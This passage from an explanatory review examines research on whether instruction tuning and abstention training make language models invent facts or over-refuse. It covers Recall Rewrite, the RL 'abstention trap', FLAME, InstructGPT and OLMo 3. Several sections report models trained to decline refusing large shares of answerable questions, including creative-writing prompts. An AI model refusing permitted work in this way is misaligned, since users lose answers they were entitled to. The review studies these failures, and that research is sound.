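Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant. When a user asks a question, components that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and components for familiar names suppress them. This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he had not written.

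Tuning can strengthen such signals. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained probes on their models' activations and found that real and invented terms were easier to separate after tuning, especially in later layers. They also report that the direction separating real from invented terms is almost perpendicular to the directions for harmful requests and question difficulty, and conclude that a model can become more cautious without losing knowledge. The angle is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random directions in a space this large are also almost perpendicular. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the reported values are about that small.

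### The cost in refused answers

A model that refuses every question never invents an answer, so abstention training has to be judged by how many useful answers it removes as well as how many false ones. It sometimes removes a great many useful answers.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer where the model had been unsure. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With only a prompt, the original model had answered 81.7% correctly. The tuned model declined 87.8% of the questions and answered 10.3% correctly, so it must have declined at least 69% of the set despite the original model having answered those questions correctly.

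The best-guess hypothesis may explain this. The tuning set contained no multiple-choice questions, so the format itself may have triggered the response the model had learned for unfamiliar questions. Qwen2.5-7B, tuned the same way, declined 45% of the set, so the size of the effect varies between models.

Reinforcement learning has its own route to excessive refusal, which Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. In the method that they and Wei and colleagues use, the model gives a group of answers to each question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

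A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving seven wrong answers with a reward of −1 each and one refusal with a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.875, so the refusal has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If one of the wrong answers had been correct, the mean would be −0.625, and the refusal would still have an advantage of 0.9. The refusal's advantage becomes negative only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Early in training, most groups that include a refusal contain no correct answer, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to recall more. If it ends up refusing every time, all the responses in a group have the same reward and learning stops.

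Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the reward for each question. Abstaining earns the full reward if no answer in the group is correct, and otherwise scores as badly as a wrong answer. They also begin with a stage that mainly pushes the model towards correct answers. Another approach is to adjust the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

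On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers with the changing reward, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with the fixed reward. Both rates may have risen partly because a single lucky guess in a group is enough to make abstaining count as an error. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth +2 and a wrong one −3, the two models are equally good.

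## Whether ordinary instruction tuning has this effect

The controlled experiments mostly used short questions with answers of a few words. They often ran for many epochs, and in some runs every answer was unfamiliar to the model. In ordinary instruction tuning, a typical answer mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims, many requests need no facts, and developers usually stop training sooner. The harm could therefore be much smaller in practice.

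### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues tested this on OASST1, the volunteer-written collection in which about a fifth of the claims that need knowledge were unfamiliar to Qwen3-4B-Base. They took the first exchange from each of 3,468 English conversations, kept the prompts and changed the answers. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, starts with the recall test for single claims. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then removes the claims that failed the test from each answer while keeping the answer's structure and style. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal. For Qwen, this removed 8,199 claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

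One original answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The base model gave 27% in all ten replies, apparently confusing this figure with dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer omits the number. Another prompt was to identify a song from its lyrics. The volunteer correctly named the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the base model always named a U2 song, so the rewritten answer is a refusal.

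The recall test probably removed some familiar claims. About 5% of the removed claims had support in at least six of the ten replies. Another 19% or so had no replies contradicting them and failed only because too few replies confirmed them.

Becker and colleagues trained the base model for five epochs on each version of the data. They then asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and for descriptions of the 500 subjects in the WildHalu test, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Language models split the responses into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia or search results. The comparison included UNITcut, an earlier method that deletes claims the base model considers improbable, without adding refusals. The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the published numbers and percentages of true claims.

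| Test | Training answers | Declined, of 500 | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | UNITcut | 0 | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 81.2% |
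| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims from the biographies, but also half of the true ones. Most of this happened because the model declined half the requests. The biographies it still wrote contained about ten true claims each, as before, while false claims fell from about 18 to eight per biography. Even this comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the model mostly declined to write about people whom the ordinarily tuned model had described badly.

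The paper's headline score makes the improvement look even larger because it counts a refusal as a fully accurate answer. On biographies, it rises from 34.1% to 76.4%. Becker and colleagues caution that the increase reflects more conservative responses, not better recall.

UNITcut had a smaller effect but shows more about the cause. It reduced false claims by about a third in biographies and a quarter on WildHalu, with almost no change in the number of true claims or refusals. Deleting claims to which the base model assigned low probability was enough to produce this reduction, without any training to abstain. However, the tuned model also made fewer claims, so it may partly have learned to give less detail. A control that deletes the same number of claims at random would help test this.

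Recall Rewrite also makes the model decline more questions that it should answer. On one set in which half the questions contained an invented concept, the ordinarily tuned model declined 51% of the unanswerable questions and about 24% of the answerable ones (calculated from the published scores). After Recall Rewrite, it declined 79% and 47%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, which need little factual knowledge. Its average on four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

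### Whether the unfamiliar claims or the refusals matter

The original answers contained unfamiliar claims and few refusals, while the rewritten ones contained familiar claims and 302 refusals. Either change could explain why the model trained on the rewritten answers was more cautious. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They varied only which claims the ordinary answers kept.

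| Familiar share of claims needing knowledge | Biographies declined | True claims in biographies | WildHalu subjects declined | True claims on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

All three copies were trained on 302 refusals, but only the copy trained on familiar claims learned to refuse often on biographies. Schulman's argument predicts this, because when the training answers contain facts the model lacks, it can no longer use familiarity to tell which prompts to answer and which to decline.

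This is the best evidence so far that training on unfamiliar claims in real instruction data encourages models to make things up. It records whether the model declined, which a test of accuracy does not. Interference with stored facts would not obviously explain why a model stops declining to write about people it knows little about.

The answers in the three sets also differed in length, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims, because unfamiliar claims are rarer than familiar ones. Longer training answers are unlikely to have caused the extra false claims, since the copy trained on the longest answers had the highest share of true ones. The similar results for the second and third sets are not surprising. The researchers usually had to discard familiar claims to balance the two kinds in the second set, so it probably kept most of the unfamiliar claims in the third.

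The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the two training sets with unfamiliar claims contained a much larger share of them than ordinary OASST1 data does. The unfamiliar claims cancelled the effect of refusals that the researchers had added. Ordinary data may contain few refusals, so a model trained on it might guess even if every answer were familiar.

The number of refusals also matters. When Becker and colleagues used the standard recall test but kept only 100 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were true instead of 56.2%. Removing unfamiliar claims seems to let a model learn from refusals, but the model still needs enough of them.

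The researchers did not check which facts about each person the base model had known, so a false claim could be an answer the model lost in tuning or one it invented. They also compared tuned models only with one another, so their results show that the choice of training answers affects how much a tuned model makes up, but not whether ordinary tuning makes it invent more than its base model does.

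### Lost answers after tuning on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Another language model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned them into short questions. The researchers applied the SliCK test to these questions and kept some of them out of training to measure what the model still knew.

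They compared ordinary tuning with self-distillation and with training only the attention layers, the two methods that limited forgetting in their controlled experiments. The last column gives the share of responses that a language model preferred on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Held-out facts right | Change from highest accuracy in any run | Change from the run's own start | Preferred responses |
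|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Ordinary tuning left the model 2.6 points less accurate than it was before tuning. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a larger fall of 7.4 points, measured from the peak of 86.9% that the model reached during tuning. Accuracy first rose to that peak probably because the model became better at answering questions. The 7.4-point fall shows how much accuracy a better method might have kept.

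Neither figure directly counts lost answers, so the number lost may be higher than the net fall. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, a fall from 820 correct answers to 795 could mean that the model lost 25 answers and gained none, or that it lost 75 and gained 50.

However, the loss may be smaller at the point where developers would normally stop training. Kaplan and colleagues took the preference scores from the fourth epoch, which they chose by early stopping, but took the accuracy scores from the end of training.

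The test also has no version of Alpaca without unfamiliar facts, so it cannot show that those facts caused the loss. The two protective methods helped, as they would if interference caused the loss, but they would also limit other changes to the model. The result still fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that full tuning on instruction data made responses less factual. Both suggest that ordinary tuning can do some harm, though far less than the 15-point loss Kaplan and colleagues found when half the training facts were unfamiliar.

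### Answers from a stronger model

Schulman expected models to invent more when trained on answers written by a better-informed model, as Alpaca was. Goldberg drew the same conclusion about the open models that developers were training on GPT output in 2023. Early results were mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT's conversations lowered factual accuracy, but imitating its short factual answers raised it.

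Wee and Baghdadi's comparison tests Schulman's prediction more directly, because it counted wrong answers separately from refusals. Their 7B model made more errors when tuned on a 13B model's targets than when tuned on its own. This was true at every length of training they tried, but the increase varied widely and was, for example, 44% after two epochs and 234% after four.

The larger model's targets also made the 7B model answer more questions, so it is useful to check the share of attempted answers that were wrong. That share was also higher at every length of training, by about 3 to 13 percentage points. Some gap would be likely even without a guessing habit, because when a model attempts more questions, they will usually include harder ones. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

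The targets in that experiment were either true answers or refusals. Ordinary imitation data, which is written by a stronger model, can also contain that model's false claims, and the model trained on the data learns to repeat them. If errors rise after such training, unfamiliar facts are therefore not necessarily the cause.

If training on answers from a better-informed source causes the problem, one remedy is to train the model on its own answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that conventional tuning often leads models to state more falsehoods. When a prompt asks for knowledge, the method replaces the human answer with one sampled from the base model. It keeps the human answer for tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts.

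In Becker and colleagues' replication, the method did not help. In biographies, 34.0% of claims were true, compared with 36.0% with the original human answers. On WildHalu, the figures were 73.0% and 76.6%. This is probably because a base model also invents facts. The model's knowledge supports an invented birthplace no better than a true but unfamiliar one, so training on the invented one also rewards guessing.

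A variant of the method, Evidence Rewrite, supports this explanation. Becker and colleagues had the base model write longer drafts, checked the drafts' claims against Wikipedia, and had another model rewrite the answers from the supported claims. The share of true claims rose to 42.3% in biographies and 80.1% on WildHalu. The model still declined almost no requests, but its biographies contained 28% fewer true claims than those of the ordinarily tuned model. The results suggest that whether an answer is true and whether the model can recall what it states matter more than who writes it.

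### The InstructGPT comparison

The best-known evidence against the idea that tuning causes hallucination comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who included Schulman, first tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to predict which answers people preferred.

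A reader of Goldberg's post objected that, in this study, the supervised model hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning. A chart in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing the models, supports this objection. It gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT, which is still between the other two rates.

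These rates, however, come from tasks such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where human raters marked whether the output contained information that was absent from the input. A false date in a summary would count, and so would a true fact that the model added from memory. The rates don't cover invented answers to closed-book questions, such as a made-up birthplace, because those questions come with no source text to compare the answer with.

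Gao's argument about demonstrators gives no reason to expect a guessing habit in such tasks. A person who summarises an article works from the same text the model sees, so a good summary does not depend on facts the model lacks. Goldberg likewise considers supervised training very effective when the prompt supplies the facts. GPT-3's high rate may also come partly from failing to do the task. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued the prompt with similar requests instead of answering.

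The figures also combine three model sizes. Another reader replied that supervised tuning did only slightly better than reinforcement learning on this measure, and only for the largest model. That is hard to reconcile with combined rates of 7.8% and 17.2%, unless the raters saw very different numbers of outputs from each size.

The study also included a closed-book test, TruthfulQA, with 817 questions. Many of them can lead a model to repeat a common myth, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic judge marked whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. The table gives results for the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt contained six example questions with answers.

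| Model | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

Supervised tuning reduced the share of untrue answers from about 72% to 49%, but the share of useful true answers hardly changed because the model mostly replaced falsehoods with replies that avoided the question. OpenAI's chart, which combines the three model sizes, shows the score on this test falling slightly after supervised tuning, from 22.4% to 20.6%, then rising to 41.3% for InstructGPT.

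These results show that supervised tuning does not always make models say more false things. Written answers can teach a model caution, and the people who wrote these answers were told to consider truthfulness. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, and a model may repeat a myth even when it has learned the correct fact. The results are therefore weak evidence about how tuning affects answers that depend on obscure facts the model never learned.

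The training data may also matter. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on a related set of prompts, of which about 12% were open questions and 46% asked for newly written text. If the instruction-tuning prompts were similar, many of the answers needed few unfamiliar facts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 epochs, although it began to overfit after one, because longer training improved human ratings. The controlled experiments found the greatest loss of stored facts after long training. Ouyang and colleagues did not check whether their model retained facts that GPT-3 had known, so it could have lost some of them without a change in its hallucination rate.

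### What finished assistants can show

Some developers have adjusted their data in response to these concerns. Meta, for example, aligned Llama 3's tuning examples with knowledge from its pretraining. The finished model's behaviour cannot show how much this helped, because it reflects every stage of training.

OLMo 3's developers released the model after each stage of tuning, so researchers can compare the stages. Becker and colleagues gave the 7B versions the same 500 biography requests.

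| OLMo 3 version | Declined | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
| After preference training | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |

The second stage trained the model to favour the better of two answers, and the third rewarded answers that a program could check. Together they removed more than half of the false claims in the biographies without reducing the number of true ones. On WildHalu, the share of true claims rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%. The biography results suggest that later training can remove much of the fabrication that supervised tuning leaves, as Schulman expected. But the data changed along with the method, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

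Alibaba's finished Qwen 3 assistant, from the same 4B family, declined to write 243 of the biographies, and 60.5% of its claims were true. It stated more true facts than the version tuned on the original OASST1 answers and fewer than half as many false ones. Becker and colleagues warn that this comparison is not controlled, because the finished model had more and different instruction data and further stages of training, and may have seen some of the test material.

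Results for larger commercial assistants, such as those Kalai and colleagues report for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, have the same limitation. Nobody can tell how many of GPT-5's errors came from tuning without running the same test on its base model or on a version tuned on different answers.

Becker and colleagues made part of that comparison for OASST1. They tuned the OLMo 3 7B base model once on the original answers and once on answers rewritten to fit its knowledge. With the rewritten answers, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and the number of refusals rose from three to 120. They did not put the model tuned on rewritten answers through the preference training or reinforcement learning that finished assistants go through, so it is unknown whether its advantage would survive those stages.
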